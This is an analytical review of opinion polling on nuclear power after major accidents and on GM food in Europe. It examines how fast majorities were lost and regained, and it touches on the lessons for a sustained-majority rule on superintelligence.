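### Measuring the three accidents across countries

Martin Bauer, a psychologist at the London School of Economics, and his colleagues offer the broadest comparison of all three accidents. Bauer spent 25 years collecting published polls on nuclear power. The database has 426 annual figures from 60 countries between 1977 and 2016, about 18% of what a complete record would contain. The team calculated the acceptance ratio for each figure.

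Some polls asked whether people favoured nuclear energy, some whether they favoured building more plants, and some whether they would accept a plant nearby. Where a country had several polls in one year, the team kept the most favourable. This raises the measured level of support, and it could also hide part of a fall, because pollsters tend to ask more often after an accident and the highest of five polls will usually be higher than the highest of two. The method could also create a false rise or fall if the kind of question changed between years.

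The median shift in acceptance from before to after each accident was −0.109 for Three Mile Island (11 countries), −0.333 for Chernobyl (17 countries) and −0.165 for Fukushima (32 countries). If these are changes in the acceptance ratio, they are large. A fall of 0.333 would take a country from an even split to one supporter for every five opponents, and half the countries in the Chernobyl group would have fallen at least that far.

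The paper's regression suggests a change much smaller than 0.165. It uses 159 annual figures from 23 countries and estimates that the acceptance ratio was 0.091 lower after Fukushima, allowing for differences in wealth, reactors and other factors. Comparing each country only with itself gives a fall of 0.102.

The likeliest explanation is that the medians measure net support, which is what the paper uses elsewhere when it compares countries' responses to Fukushima. If $a$ is the acceptance ratio and $u$ is the share of people with no opinion, then

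$$\text{net support} = (1-u)(2a-1).$$

Any change in the ratio therefore produces a change in net support that is $2(1-u)$ times as large. With no undecided people, the multiplier is 2. With 15% undecided, the average in Bauer's database, it is 1.7. Dividing the medians by these numbers gives:

| | Reported median shift | Implied change in acceptance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | −0.109 | −0.05 to −0.06 |
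| Chernobyl | −0.333 | −0.17 to −0.20 |
| Fukushima | −0.165 | −0.08 to −0.10 |

The converted figure for Fukushima matches the regression estimate. The two calculations cover different countries and years, so the match isn't proof, but it makes the smaller numbers safer to use.

Even these smaller changes are enough to end a narrow majority. The average acceptance ratio in Bauer's data was 0.523 in 2010, so a fall of 0.09 would bring it to about 0.43. A country would have needed a ratio of about 0.6 before Fukushima, or nearly 0.7 before Chernobyl, to still have more supporters than opponents after an average fall. In many countries the loss after Fukushima was partly temporary. A later poll reported by NS Energy found that support had risen in 21 of 24 countries since April 2011.

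### Why some countries reacted more than others

The drop in support varied widely between countries. In Lithuania, net support fell from +19 to −80 after Fukushima, while in Finland it fell by only 7 points. Bauer and colleagues compare two explanations for such differences.

They call the first the event and effect model. It treats opinion as a response to physical and other measurable facts, such as a country's distance from the accident, how many reactors it has and how long it has run them. Their example is *Effect of the Fukushima nuclear disaster on global public acceptance* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2013), which used a WIN-Gallup poll of 42 countries taken within a month of the accident. The study found that support fell more in countries with long experience of running reactors and in those where governments put pressure on the media. Countries that got more of their power from nuclear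 energy were more accepting afterwards. Support also fell more in countries further from Japan, which is surprising if fear of radiation was the cause.

The finding about distance has not held up. Latré, Perko and Thijssen (2017), in *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident*, reanalysed the same poll with a method that allows for the grouping of respondents within countries. They found that support fell more, rather than less, in countries closer to Japan, but distance no longer had a significant effect when they left out China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam. Neither nuclear power's share of electricity nor press freedom made a significant difference to the overall change.

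Bauer and colleagues tested the model on their own historical polls from 28 countries and also found no significant effect of distance, unless they included Japan. Their basic version explains about 43% of the differences between countries, even after adjusting for its use of nine explanatory factors, so their conclusion that the model explains "very little variance" understates it. The better objection is that the results are unstable, because less press freedom went with a smaller loss of support in their data, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found.

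Chernobyl's fallout spread across Europe, and Hohenemser and Renn found a clear positive relationship between the average radiation dose in a country and the rise in opposition to nuclear power there. Opposition rose by about 30 points in Finland, Greece and Yugoslavia but by only 12 in France and 6 in the United States, which received almost no fallout. Differences in exposure can explain much less of how countries reacted to Fukushima, because almost everyone outside Japan experienced it only through the news.

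Bauer and colleagues prefer a second explanation, the challenge and response model. On this view, people far from an accident interpret it through their country's collective memory of nuclear power, formed by earlier accidents, debates and commemorations. If so, a country's response to Fukushima should resemble its response to Chernobyl 25 years earlier. The correlation between the two is 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. Italy, for instance, had the largest fall in support after both accidents.

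The correlation is based on only 11 countries. The usual 95% confidence interval for a sample of that size runs from about 0.48 to 0.96, so the true correlation could be moderate or almost perfect. One extreme case, such as Italy, can also strongly affect the result.

The Chernobyl figures behind the correlation also disagree with polls from the time. Bauer and colleagues group the United States with Denmark, France and Germany, where support fell by about 32 points on average after Chernobyl. The range they give for the group implies that American support fell by more than 30 points, but Hohenemser and Renn recorded a rise of only 6 points in American opposition. In Finland, by contrast, Hohenemser and Renn found one of the largest increases in opposition anywhere, while Bauer and colleagues place the country in a group whose average fall in support was under 15 points. Finland then had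 the smallest response to Fukushima of all 11 countries, so on Hohenemser and Renn's numbers it is a clear counterexample to the memory model.

Three Mile Island doesn't fit the model well either. Countries' responses to it barely correlate with their responses to Chernobyl (0.08, again across 11 countries). Bauer and colleagues say the memory of Three Mile Island has faded, but that explains the lack of a link with Fukushima better than the lack of one with Chernobyl, which happened only seven years later. Even a strong correlation between responses to Chernobyl and Fukushima wouldn't show that memory was the cause, because a lasting feature of a country, such as a powerful anti-nuclear movement, could produce similar reactions to both.

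*Nuclear attitudes after Chernobyl* (Eiser, Hannover and colleagues, 1990) offers more direct evidence that national debates matter. It reports a survey of 840 people at universities in five countries, taken in the month after the accident. Their reactions to the accident were closely related to their views on whatever nuclear issues were being debated in their country. But they were surveyed only after the accident, which may have changed those views.

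Knowing whether recently gained support is the first to go would help in setting a rule about lasting majorities. Bauer and colleagues conclude that it is, because the countries where support had risen most between 1996 and 2010 were the most disappointed by Fukushima. Their own grouping of countries contradicts this. The largest falls, averaging 42 points of net support, came in Bulgaria, Hungary, Lithuania and Romania, where support had been high without such a rise beforehand. These four cases do show that a large majority can disappear quickly, even after years of high support.

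### Following the same people through Chernobyl

None of the surveys described so far questioned the same people before and after an accident, so they can't show whether those who turned against nuclear power changed their minds for good. A Dutch panel study, *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* (Verplanken, 1989), questioned the same people two months before the Chernobyl accident and one month, six months and 19 months after it.

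Attitudes were more hostile one month after Chernobyl and had softened by six months, but at the end of 1987 the panel was more anti-nuclear than at any earlier point. A study that ended at six months would have found only a shock followed by a recovery. The panel members' estimates of the chance of a catastrophic accident at a Dutch plant jumped after Chernobyl and kept rising throughout the study. Their belief in the benefits of nuclear power did not change at first but weakened later. The accident seems to have caused an immediate loss of support, followed by a partial rebound and then a further decline.

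Repeated questioning may have kept nuclear power on these people's minds, but national polls also show a lasting effect. Hohenemser and Renn found that opposition stayed above its pre-accident level in every country they examined. In Yugoslavia, it rose from 42% to 78% within three months and was still 24 points above its pre-accident level a year later.

Average opinion can also stay stable while individuals change their minds. *The stability of nuclear attitudes after Chernobyl* describes a panel of 286 people surveyed five times between December 1986 and October 1988. The group's average attitude was considerably more stable than its members' individual attitudes. Supporters of nuclear power changed their views more than opponents did, and were more ambivalent about its risks and benefits. If the same is true of other technologies, a majority in favour is less secure than an equally large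 majority against. Two polls a year apart showing 55% support for superintelligence would then be weaker evidence of settled opinion than two showing 55% opposition.

When no earlier survey exists, pollsters sometimes ask people to recall what they used to think. After Fukushima, the WIN-Gallup poll asked respondents for their current view of nuclear energy, then whether they had heard about the earthquake and the nuclear accident, and then what their view had been before the earthquake. Bauer and colleagues say that people questioned this way overstate how much their views have changed. Latré and colleagues also expected some exaggeration, because the questions had just reminded people of the accident, but they note that most research on recall finds the opposite.

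There is little evidence that people overstated how much their views changed after Fukushima. Bauer and colleagues don't show a direct comparison between recalled and measured change in the same countries. In Latré and colleagues' analysis, support fell from a recalled 51% before the accident to 46.5% afterwards. That 4.5-point fall is about half of what Bauer and colleagues estimate from polls taken before and after the accident. The comparison gives no sign that people exaggerated the change, but it doesn't prove they understated it, because the countries differ.

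There is a stronger hint of it after Three Mile Island. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* cites a poll in which 42% of Americans said the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, far more than the 12% or 13% who seem to have switched sides. Many of the 42% may have already opposed it, or still supported it but less strongly.

The Dutch panel provides the best test, because Verplanken could compare what individuals said about their own change with the answers they had given before the accident. The two were only weakly related. People are therefore poor judges of how much an accident has changed their opinions, whether or not they exaggerate on average, and measuring its effect requires answers collected beforehand. A sustained-majority rule would supply these if its regular polling had begun before the accident.

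## How support for nuclear power came back

Gallup has asked Americans since 1994 whether they favour or oppose using nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide electricity. It finished one of its polls on nuclear energy five days before the Fukushima accident, which provides a baseline that most studies of accidents lack. The last column of the table shows how many people said in the same month that they worried "a great deal" about the availability and affordability of energy.

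| | Favour | Oppose | Worried about energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 57% | 37% | not available |
| 2001 | 46% | 48% | 46% |
| 2004 | 56% | 39% | 35% |
| 2010 | 62% | 33% | 38% |
| 2011 (before Fukushima) | 57% | 38% | 46% |
| 2012 | 57% | 40% | 48% |
| 2015 | 51% | 43% | 28% |
| 2016 | 44% | 54% | 27% |
| 2019 | 49% | 49% | 28% |
| 2022 | 51% | 47% | 47% |
| 2023 | 55% | 44% | 41% |
| 2025 | 61% | 35% | 35% |

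Support for nuclear power was the same a year after the Fukushima accident as just before it. It reached its lowest point in 2016, five years after the accident, which is the only time Gallup has found a majority opposed. Support has since risen 17 points, to within a point of its 2010 record high.

The low comes from a single poll. The seven-point drop from 2015 is only slightly larger than the margin of error on the difference, and Scientific American's *Do the Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Energy?* notes that a University of Texas poll two months earlier gave "a bit of a different story". But the longer decline from 57% in 2012 is much too large to be noise.

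Riffkin (2016), in *For First Time, Majority in U.S. Oppose Nuclear Energy*, argued that safety fears could not explain the fall in support, because there had been no major accident since 2011. The lack of a recent accident does not rule out safety fears, since an accident can affect opinion slowly, as Chernobyl did in the Dutch panel. But a delayed reaction to Fukushima would be an odd explanation for the changes between 2015 and 2016, when support fell from 68% to 53% among Republicans and from 42% to 34% among Democrats, and hardly changed among independents.

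### Oil prices, party and climate

Gallup attributes the recovery to energy prices. *Americans' Support for Nuclear Energy Highest in a Decade* (2023) reports that Americans have generally been more open to nuclear energy when oil was expensive. The link must be indirect, because the United States gets hardly any of its electricity from oil and petrol cars can't run on nuclear power. Expensive petrol might still make people feel that the country needs more energy of every kind.

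If energy prices drive support for nuclear energy, support should follow worry about energy. For a while it did, with a correlation of 0.68 across the 11 years between 2004 and 2019 in which Gallup asked about both. Adding 2001, 2022, 2023 and 2025 cuts the correlation to 0.29, which with 15 readings can't be distinguished from no relationship. In 2001 nearly half of Americans were very worried about energy, yet support was close to its lowest. Worry then fell by 19 points in two years, while support for expanding nuclear energy, which Gallup asked about separately, barely changed (44% in 2001 and 43% in 2003). The period from 2022 to 2025 is the hardest to explain by price, because worry fell by 12 points while support for nuclear energy rose by 10. Cheap energy may well have contributed to the low in 2016, but high prices don't account for most of the recovery.

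Party explains the latest part of the rise better. Between 2023 and 2025, support rose from 62% to 74% among Republicans and from 56% to 64% among independents, while Democrats stayed at 46%. Voters may be following their leaders, but the older figures don't fit that pattern neatly, because a Democratic president's backing evidently did not put Republicans off. Republican support peaked at 76% in 2009, just after Barack Obama took office, and Democratic support peaked the same year at 54%. Overall support reached its record a year later, shortly after Obama announced loan guarantees for the first new American reactors in three decades (Riffkin, 2015, *U.S. Support for Nuclear Energy at 51%*).

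Climate concern is a weaker explanation for those two years. Gallup attributed the 2025 result partly to "growing openness to nuclear power as a low-emission energy source", but most of the people who had become more open were not those who worry about emissions. A record 79% of Republicans in the same poll wanted the country to concentrate on oil, gas and coal. In ecoAmerica's *American Climate Perspectives 2025* (2025), people rated reliability, economic growth and energy independence, along with cutting pollution, as important reasons to support nuclear energy. These answers show which arguments people find agreeable, but they don't show what changed anyone's mind.

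Climate may have mattered more to Democrats, and somewhat earlier. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that the share of Democrats who want more emphasis on nuclear power rose by 10 points between 2021 and 2026, to 42%. During that period, Joe Biden included nuclear power in his plan for carbon-free electricity, so climate concern and party loyalty would both have pushed Democrats toward supporting it.

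### More nuclear power, but not nearby

The 2026 poll found that 46% of Americans want the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, the highest figure since Gallup first asked in 2013 and 14 points above the 2019 low. Another 26% want the same emphasis as now, and 25% want less. The previous year's 61% came from a different question, so the two figures don't show a fall in support.

In the same poll, 53% of Americans still opposed building a nuclear plant in their area, while 45% were in favour. Opposition was 63% in 2001 and 59% in 2007, when Gallup last asked, and the share strongly opposed has fallen from 44% to 34% since 2007. The comparison is imperfect because Gallup (2026) alternated the order of this question and one about building a data centre locally, which may have affected the answers of people who heard the data centre question first.

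A clear majority of Americans favours using nuclear energy, slightly less than half want more of it, and a minority would accept it near their homes. Whether majority support has returned depends on which kind of support a government needs.

### Japan since 2011

Japan had 54 reactors before the Fukushima accident and shut all of them down afterwards. The Asahi Shimbun, a national newspaper, has asked people by telephone every year since 2013 whether the idle plants should restart, and their answers track almost the whole course of public opinion since the accident.

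| | For restarting | Against | Acceptance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2021 | about 30% | 50–60% | 33–38% |
| 2022 | 38% | 47% | 45% |
| 2023 | 51% | 42% | 55% |
| 2024 | 50% | 35% | 59% |
| 2026 | 51% | 35% | 59% |

The figures up to 2023 come from World Nuclear News' *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts*, the 2024 figures from The Asahi Shimbun (2024), and the latest from an agency report, NAMPA's *Over Half of Japanese Support Restarting Nuclear Power Plants* (2026). The series has no reading from before 2011 because there was no national shutdown to reverse then. It therefore shows when supporters overtook opponents, but not whether nuclear power is as popular as it was before the accident.

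Supporters first outnumbered opponents in February 2023, almost 12 years after the accident. Support has not grown since then, but opposition has dropped by 7 points and the undecided share has doubled from 7% to 14%. The lead has therefore widened because people stopped opposing nuclear power without starting to support it.

Other pollsters date the change to 2022. Bloomberg's *Most Japanese Back Nuclear Power for First Time Since Fukushima* reports that 53% supported restarting nuclear plants and 38% opposed it in a poll that March by the business newspaper Nikkei. Nikkei's question added "if safety can be ensured", which removes the most common objection. The news agency Jiji found more support than opposition that July, but it has never found a majority for restarts. Jiji Press' *Over 40 Pct Back Restart of Nuclear Plants* (2025) reports 48.4% in favor and 27.9% against in July 2022,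 and 44.7% in favor and 26.1% against in December 2025. The acceptance ratio was 63% both times.

Agreeing to restart an existing reactor is also a limited kind of support. In August 2022, according to Jeong, in *Japanese Government's 'Consideration of New and Expanded Nuclear Power Plants'*, an Asahi poll found 58% against building new reactors or expanding plants and only 34% in favour. The Japan Atomic Energy Relations Organization (JAERO), which promotes understanding of nuclear power and works with the electricity companies, asks 1,200 people a year about the long term. These are results from JAERO's *原子力に関する世論調査* (2025), its yearly opinion survey:

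| | 2014 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand, or keep at the level before the accident | 10.1% | 11.3% | 18.3% |
| Use for now but phase out gradually | 47.8% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| End immediately | 16.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% |
| Don't know | 20.6% | 23.8% | 33.1% |

Even in 2024, people in Japan who wanted nuclear power to end sooner or later outnumbered those who wanted to keep it by more than two to one. JAERO emphasizes in its summary that 58.1% accept nuclear power for the time being, but more than two-thirds of that group want to phase it out. The majority for restarts therefore includes people who want a slow exit from nuclear power.

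The obvious trigger for the change in 2022 and 2023 was the energy crisis after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In Asahi's 2023 poll, 81% of respondents said rising energy costs had become a greater burden on their daily lives. Adnkronos' *2026 POLLS* (2026), a Jiji report, links the stronger calls for nuclear power to soaring bills and adds that the government now expects artificial intelligence to increase demand for electricity.

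Prices alone can't explain why support lasted. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of people in JAERO's survey who were concerned about the war's effect on Japan's energy fell by 11 points, to 33.3%. Yet support for keeping or expanding nuclear power barely changed, and support for restarts in Asahi's polling held steady. American support grew as worry about energy receded.

Hostility to nuclear power in Japan had been declining for years before the crisis. The share of people who wanted an immediate end to nuclear power fell from 16.9% in 2016 to 7.5% in 2021, and the share who associate it with being untrustworthy has returned to roughly its level before the accident. Most likely, many people had gradually become less firmly opposed, and high bills then gave them a reason to accept restarts. Seeing reactors run safely may have helped soften opposition, but it was slow to produce a majority.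 World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan* notes that the first two reactors restarted in August and October 2015, more than seven years before supporters overtook opponents in Asahi's poll.

People who live near a plant are harder to persuade in Japan too. Jiji Press' *Over 60 Pct Negative about Restart of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Plant* (2025) reports that 61% of residents within 30 kilometres of the plant, which belongs to the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi, thought the conditions for restarting it had not been met. One of the plant's reactors restarted about ten weeks later.

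### How long a lost majority takes to return

| | Majority lost | Supporters ahead again | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, restarting reactors | 2011 | 2022 or 2023 | 11–12 years |
| US, building or expanding | 1979 to early 1980s | between 2003 and 2006 | over 20 years |
| US, using nuclear energy | 2016, without an accident | 2022 or 2023 | 6–7 years |

The American figure for building plants combines results from two different poll questions. Harris found more people against new plants than for them in the autumn after Three Mile Island, while Gallup found that support for expanding nuclear energy rose from 43% in 2003 to 55% in 2006. Support may have briefly reached a majority between the Harris and Gallup polls. Majority support for using nuclear energy came sooner, with 57% in favour by 1994, although an industry group co-sponsored that poll. Bisconti found opinion on use about evenly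 divided in 1983, so there may not have been a large opposing majority to overcome. The 1994 majority was gone by 2001, when Gallup found an even split, but had returned by 2004.

When a serious accident ends majority support for nuclear power, the majority probably takes 10 to 25 years to return, with support for running existing reactors recovering sooner than support for building more. American supporters also lost their majority without an accident, and regaining it took most of a decade.

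This estimate rests on very few cases. Civilian nuclear power has had three major accidents, and the estimate draws on only two countries, both of which saw a majority return. Including any country where a majority has not yet returned would lengthen the average, and a country whose voters or parliament gave up nuclear power in the meantime might never provide a comparable figure.

The polls also don't show whether support recovered because time passed or because of events in the meantime. Japan's majority returned 11 or 12 years after Fukushima at least partly because Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. If Russia had invaded in 2016, the majority might have returned much sooner, and without the invasion opponents might still be ahead. Climate policy changed over the same years and gave governments of both left and right a new reason to promote reactors. Cohort replacement over two decades may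 also have contributed to the American recovery.

Nuclear power also had the advantage of never going away. American reactors kept running after Three Mile Island, and Japan could restart a few plants while most of the public was still opposed. If governments prohibited superintelligence, it would not build up a similar operating record while its supporters waited for opinion to recover.

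## Lasting rejection of genetically modified food in Europe

Nuclear power lost majorities after accidents and slowly regained some of them. Genetically modified (GM) food lost support across most of Europe without a comparable accident, and support had shown little sign of recovery by 2010. GM food comes from plants or micro-organisms whose genes scientists have altered, for instance to make a crop resist disease. Eurobarometer, the EU's polling programme, has the longest record of European opinion on GM food. It covered biotechnology seven times between 1991 and 2010, each time with a new sample of about 1,000 people in most countries.

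### Optimism recovered but support for GM food did not

Every one of the seven surveys asked whether biotechnology "will improve our way of life" over the next 20 years, have no effect or make things worse. Until 2005, half the respondents heard the term "genetic engineering" instead, which people liked less. The EU figures come from Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues (2006), in *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005*, and from the European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010):

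| | 1991 | 1999 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology will improve our way of life | 50% | 41% | 52% | 53% |
| Biotechnology will make things worse | 11% | 23% | 12% | 20% |

Optimism about biotechnology had returned to its 1991 level by 2005. It then held steady, but pessimism rose again, mostly because fewer people expected the technology to have no effect.

From 1996 the surveys also asked whether people agreed that GM food "should be encouraged". The table compares answers to the two questions in three countries. The optimism index is the percentage of optimists minus the percentage of pessimists, divided by the share of people who gave an opinion. The GM food figures are acceptance ratios.

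| | 1991 | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, optimism index | 82 | 67 | 61 | 71 | 75 | 74 |
| Spain, GM food | – | 66% | 58% | 61% | 53% | 35% |
| UK, optimism index | 53 | 26 | 5 | 17 | 50 | 50 |
| UK, GM food | – | 52% | 37% | 46% | 35% | 44% |
| Greece, optimism index | 70 | 22 | −33 | 12 | 19 | 35 |
| Greece, GM food | – | 49% | 21% | 26% | 14% | 10% |

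No country surveyed in 2010 had more supporters of GM food than opponents. Of the 15 countries that were EU members in 1996, only Austria had a higher acceptance ratio by 2010, up one point from a very low start. British support rose and fell twice but never returned to its 1996 level. Greek support halved after 1999, even though Greeks became far more optimistic about biotechnology over the same period.

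Across the whole EU, 27% agreed in 2005 that GM food should be encouraged and 57% disagreed. By 2010 the figures were 23% and 61%. (The text of the European Commission's 2010 report gives 27% and 57% as the new figures, but Gaskell and colleagues had already reported the 27% for 2005, and the other pair in the 2010 report's chart is 23% and 61%.)

The two series probably diverged because "biotechnology" can bring different things to mind. Gaskell and colleagues suggest that people thought mainly of GM crops in the 1990s and of medical research in the 2000s. Europeans already judged the two differently in 1999, when they were very positive about genetic tests for inherited diseases and medicines made with modified bacteria but were turning against GM food. A poll about AI in general could likewise be a poor guide to whether people want superintelligence.

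### Majorities that lasted for years and then disappeared

In the Netherlands and Finland, supporters of GM food outnumbered opponents in 1996, 1999 and 2002. By 2005 the acceptance ratio had dropped from 52% to 27% in the Netherlands and from 56% to 38% in Finland. In Spain, supporters outnumbered opponents in four surveys over nine years but had lost their majority by 2010. A rule requiring a majority sustained for six years among people with an opinion could have led to the approval of GM food in the Netherlands and Finland in 2002, three years before clear majorities there opposed it.

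A change in how interviewers described GM food may explain part of the drop in support between 2002 and 2005. In 1999 they described it as using biotechnology to make food higher in protein, keep it fresh for longer or change its taste (Gaskell, 2000, *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*). By 2005 the examples were resistance to plant disease, better food quality and faster growth, which offer less to the shopper. But the new description can't explain all of the drop, because support rose in Italy and stayed level in Portugal over the same three years.

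Spain's 18-point fall after 2005 is harder to dismiss, since the description hardly changed. It is also too large to be noise, even though a typical country's figure in 2005 had a margin of error of about 5 points because only half of each national sample answered the GM food questions. But the context did change, because in 2010 the question about encouraging GM food came last in a list of ten statements, one of which called GM food "fundamentally unnatural".

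Spain's majority had also depended on leaving out the undecided. In 2005, the acceptance ratio, which counts only people with an opinion, was 53%. But more than a third of Spanish respondents had no opinion, and only 34% of all respondents supported GM food. It would have fallen short in Spain if approval had required a majority of all adults.

Gaskell's team also looked at which kind of support had gone. They sorted people by whether they thought GM food was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. About half of respondents fitted one of three common patterns, and the researchers called them the "decided public":

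| | 1996 | 1999 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters who see no risk | 31% | 22% | 25% |
| Supporters who see a risk but accept it | 30% | 25% | 17% |
| Opponents | 39% | 53% | 58% |

Both kinds of support fell between 1996 and 1999. After 1999, support fell further only among people who saw a risk and accepted it. The EU gained ten members between the last two surveys, so the samples aren't strictly comparable, but Gaskell and colleagues found the same shift in many individual countries. People who already think a technology is dangerous may be especially likely to stop supporting it.

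### Whether GM food offered shoppers anything

The first GM crops mostly helped farmers by making weeds and insects easier to control. Gaskell calls their lack of usefulness to consumers their "Achilles heel". In the 1999 survey, the less useful an application of biotechnology seemed to people, the riskier and less acceptable they judged it. Europeans accepted risks from genetically engineered medicines because they could see what the medicines were for.

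Survey answers about buying GM food fit this explanation. In 2005, 56% of Europeans said they would buy it if it were healthier, and 51% if it contained less pesticide residue. Only 44% would buy it if the authorities had approved it, and 36% if it were cheaper. The purchases were hypothetical, and people may care more about price in a shop than they admit to an interviewer.

But a question about apples in the 2010 survey suggests that a benefit isn't enough. Interviewers described apples modified to resist disease, which would need less pesticide. When the new gene came from another species, 33% were in favour, compared with 23% for GM food in general, so the benefit may have won some people over, but not a majority. Support was 55% when the gene came from another apple or a plant that could naturally cross with one, a method called cisgenesis. The promised benefit was much the same for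 both kinds, so most of the 22-point gap must come from how people felt about the method.

Statistical analyses disagree about which beliefs best predict whether Europeans approve of GM food. In the 2005 data, the best predictors were the belief that GM food was useful and confidence in regulation, while perceived risk was the weakest of the four tested. In the 2010 data, perceived safety was by far the strongest predictor, ahead of benefits, fairness and unease about unnaturalness. The surveys asked different questions, which may explain the disagreement. Neither analysis can show that the beliefs came before the attitude, because people who already dislike GM food tend to call it both useless and unsafe.

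### Mad cow disease and the events of 1996–1999

In March 1996 the British government acknowledged that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease by eating beef from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". Ministers had spent years assuring the public that beef was safe. Gaskell argues that BSE and other food scares made Europeans more sensitive about what they ate. The 1999 survey gives this some support, since more of the decided public opposed GM food (53%) than GM crops (34%).

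The timing fits the BSE explanation less well. Eurobarometer first asked about GM food in the autumn of 1996, months after the announcement about BSE, and 61% of the decided public still supported it. Trust later recovered, but support for GM food did not. Confidence in the biotechnology industry rose sharply between 1999 and 2010, and *The 2010 Eurobarometer on the life sciences* (2011) reports "less criticism of technology based on distrust in government and industry". BSE may well have made Europeans quicker to turn against GM food, but distrust doesn't explain why they stayed opposed.

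Several events between the 1996 and 1999 surveys could have set off the decline. American exporters began shipping GM soya to Europe without separating or labelling it, so shoppers couldn't choose to avoid it. In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and within three days the press was writing about eugenics and designer babies. British supermarkets then withdrew GM products, mainly to compete with a small chain that had done so first. People in Gaskell's focus groups took the withdrawals as confirmation that the food was unsafe.

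From late 1998 to 2004 the EU approved no new GM crops. Gaskell and colleagues wonder whether this moratorium increased people's fears too, since a pause suggests a problem. They also mention resentment of a World Trade Organization ruling against Europe, but it came in 2006, after the 2005 interviews.

Differences between countries suggest that national events mattered. In Greece, where campaigners organised supermarket boycotts, the acceptance ratio fell by 28 points between 1996 and 1999. It fell by 15 points in Britain, 6 in the Netherlands and 5 in Germany, and rose by 4 in Austria. News of Dolly reached all five countries, so it can't explain these differences.

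General optimism about biotechnology was also falling before these events. The British index dropped 27 points between 1991 and 1996, more than in the following three years. There is no earlier reading for GM food itself, and the surveys were too far apart, at three years, to show whether support fell suddenly or gradually.

The events of the late 1990s plausibly triggered the loss of support, but they do not explain well why it lasted. By 2005 the EU had approved new crops and made GM labels compulsory, which dealt with the complaint about choice. Yet support was still lower than in 1999 in most of the countries that were EU members that year.

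### Nothing to get used to

GM food never became common in Europe. In 2009, EU farmers planted about 95,000 hectares of GM crops, less than 0.1% of the world total. In GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, a coalition of farming and food groups that campaigns against GM food attributes this near absence to opposition from consumers and the market. If the coalition is right, rejection sustained itself. People didn't want GM food, so shops stocked almost none, and people had no chance to eat it for years without harm.

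Couples who wanted IVF could use it even if their neighbours disapproved, and each healthy baby gave the neighbours some evidence that it was safe. Shoppers who are happy to eat GM food don't have that option if no supermarket sells it.

National figures seem to support this explanation. In 2010 the acceptance ratio averaged 33% in the six EU countries that grew GM crops, 20% in the six that banned them, and 20% in Switzerland, which has a renewable moratorium on growing them. But governments may allow GM crops where voters mind them less. Although Spain had grown them on tens of thousands of hectares, opinion there went from clear majority support to clear majority opposition. This shows only that growing GM crops didn't preserve public support. GM maize in Europe is mostly fed to animals, so few Spaniards had knowingly eaten it.

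In 2010, 82% of Europeans had heard of GM food, and more than half had discussed it or looked for information about it. But how familiar people were with GM food was only weakly related to whether they thought it safe or beneficial, which is further evidence against the familiarity hypothesis. With nanotechnology, by contrast, people who had taken an active interest were much more positive.

### American and Canadian opinion

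The United States provides a rough test of whether eating GM food leads people to accept it. Gaskell notes that US regulators settled their rules before the products arrived, and that farmers planted millions of acres while the public was "apparently untroubled". Processed foods soon contained GM maize and soya and did not have to be labelled, so most Americans were eating GM food before they had reason to form an opinion about it.

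In 2005 researchers put similar questions to 1,200 Americans, 2,000 Canadians and the Eurobarometer sample. Gaskell and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 10:

| | Europe | US | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve, with current or tighter regulation | 45% | 61% | 53% |
| Useful for society | 4.6 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Risky | 6.1 | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| Morally acceptable | 4.6 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
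| Confidence in current regulation | 3.9 | 4.3 | 3.9 |

The 45% figure for Europe is much higher than the 27% who wanted GM food encouraged that year, largely because it includes people who would approve only under stricter rules.

Americans viewed GM food more favourably than Europeans did, but without enthusiasm. They rated its usefulness and risk close to the middle of the scale and had little confidence in its regulation. They differed most from Europeans on whether it was morally acceptable. Years of eating GM food may have removed Americans' sense that it was wrong without persuading them that it was very useful.

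Like Americans, Canadians had been eating GM food since the 1990s, yet they did not consider it more useful or less risky than Europeans did. They were more likely to call it morally acceptable and to approve of it, which is consistent with a modest effect of exposure. But there is no comparable survey from before GM food went on sale in North America, so Americans may have been more accepting from the start.

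Their acceptance was also less secure than the approval figure suggests. Gaskell writes that by 2000 the controversy in Europe had begun to worry Americans, and some US manufacturers had started using non-GM ingredients in baby food. The British focus groups showed that people may not react calmly when they find out they have been eating something for years without knowing it.

### Less worried, or just not thinking about it

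Some later surveys appear to show that European opposition has faded. The European Food Safety Authority's *2019 Eurobarometer on Food Safety in the EU* reports home interviews with 27,655 people, about 27% of whom said that GM ingredients in food or drink concerned them. *2019 Eurobarometer Reveals Most Europeans Hardly Care About GMOs*, from ISAAA, an organisation that promotes GM crops, compares this with 66% in 2010 and concludes that concern had more than halved. ISAAA's *Europeans Now Less Skeptic About GMOs* reports a paper by the biologist Mihael Cristin Ichim that extends the comparison back to 2005, when the figure was 63%.

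These figures don't form a trend, because the question changed. In 2005 and 2010 people rated how worried they were about each item on a list, and could say they were worried about all of them. From 2019 they picked out the topics that concerned them most, which lowers the figure for every topic. In EFSA's *Food Safety in the EU* (2025), even the most common concern, pesticide residues, reached only 39%, so the fall from 66% to 27% is weak evidence of how opinion on GM food has changed.

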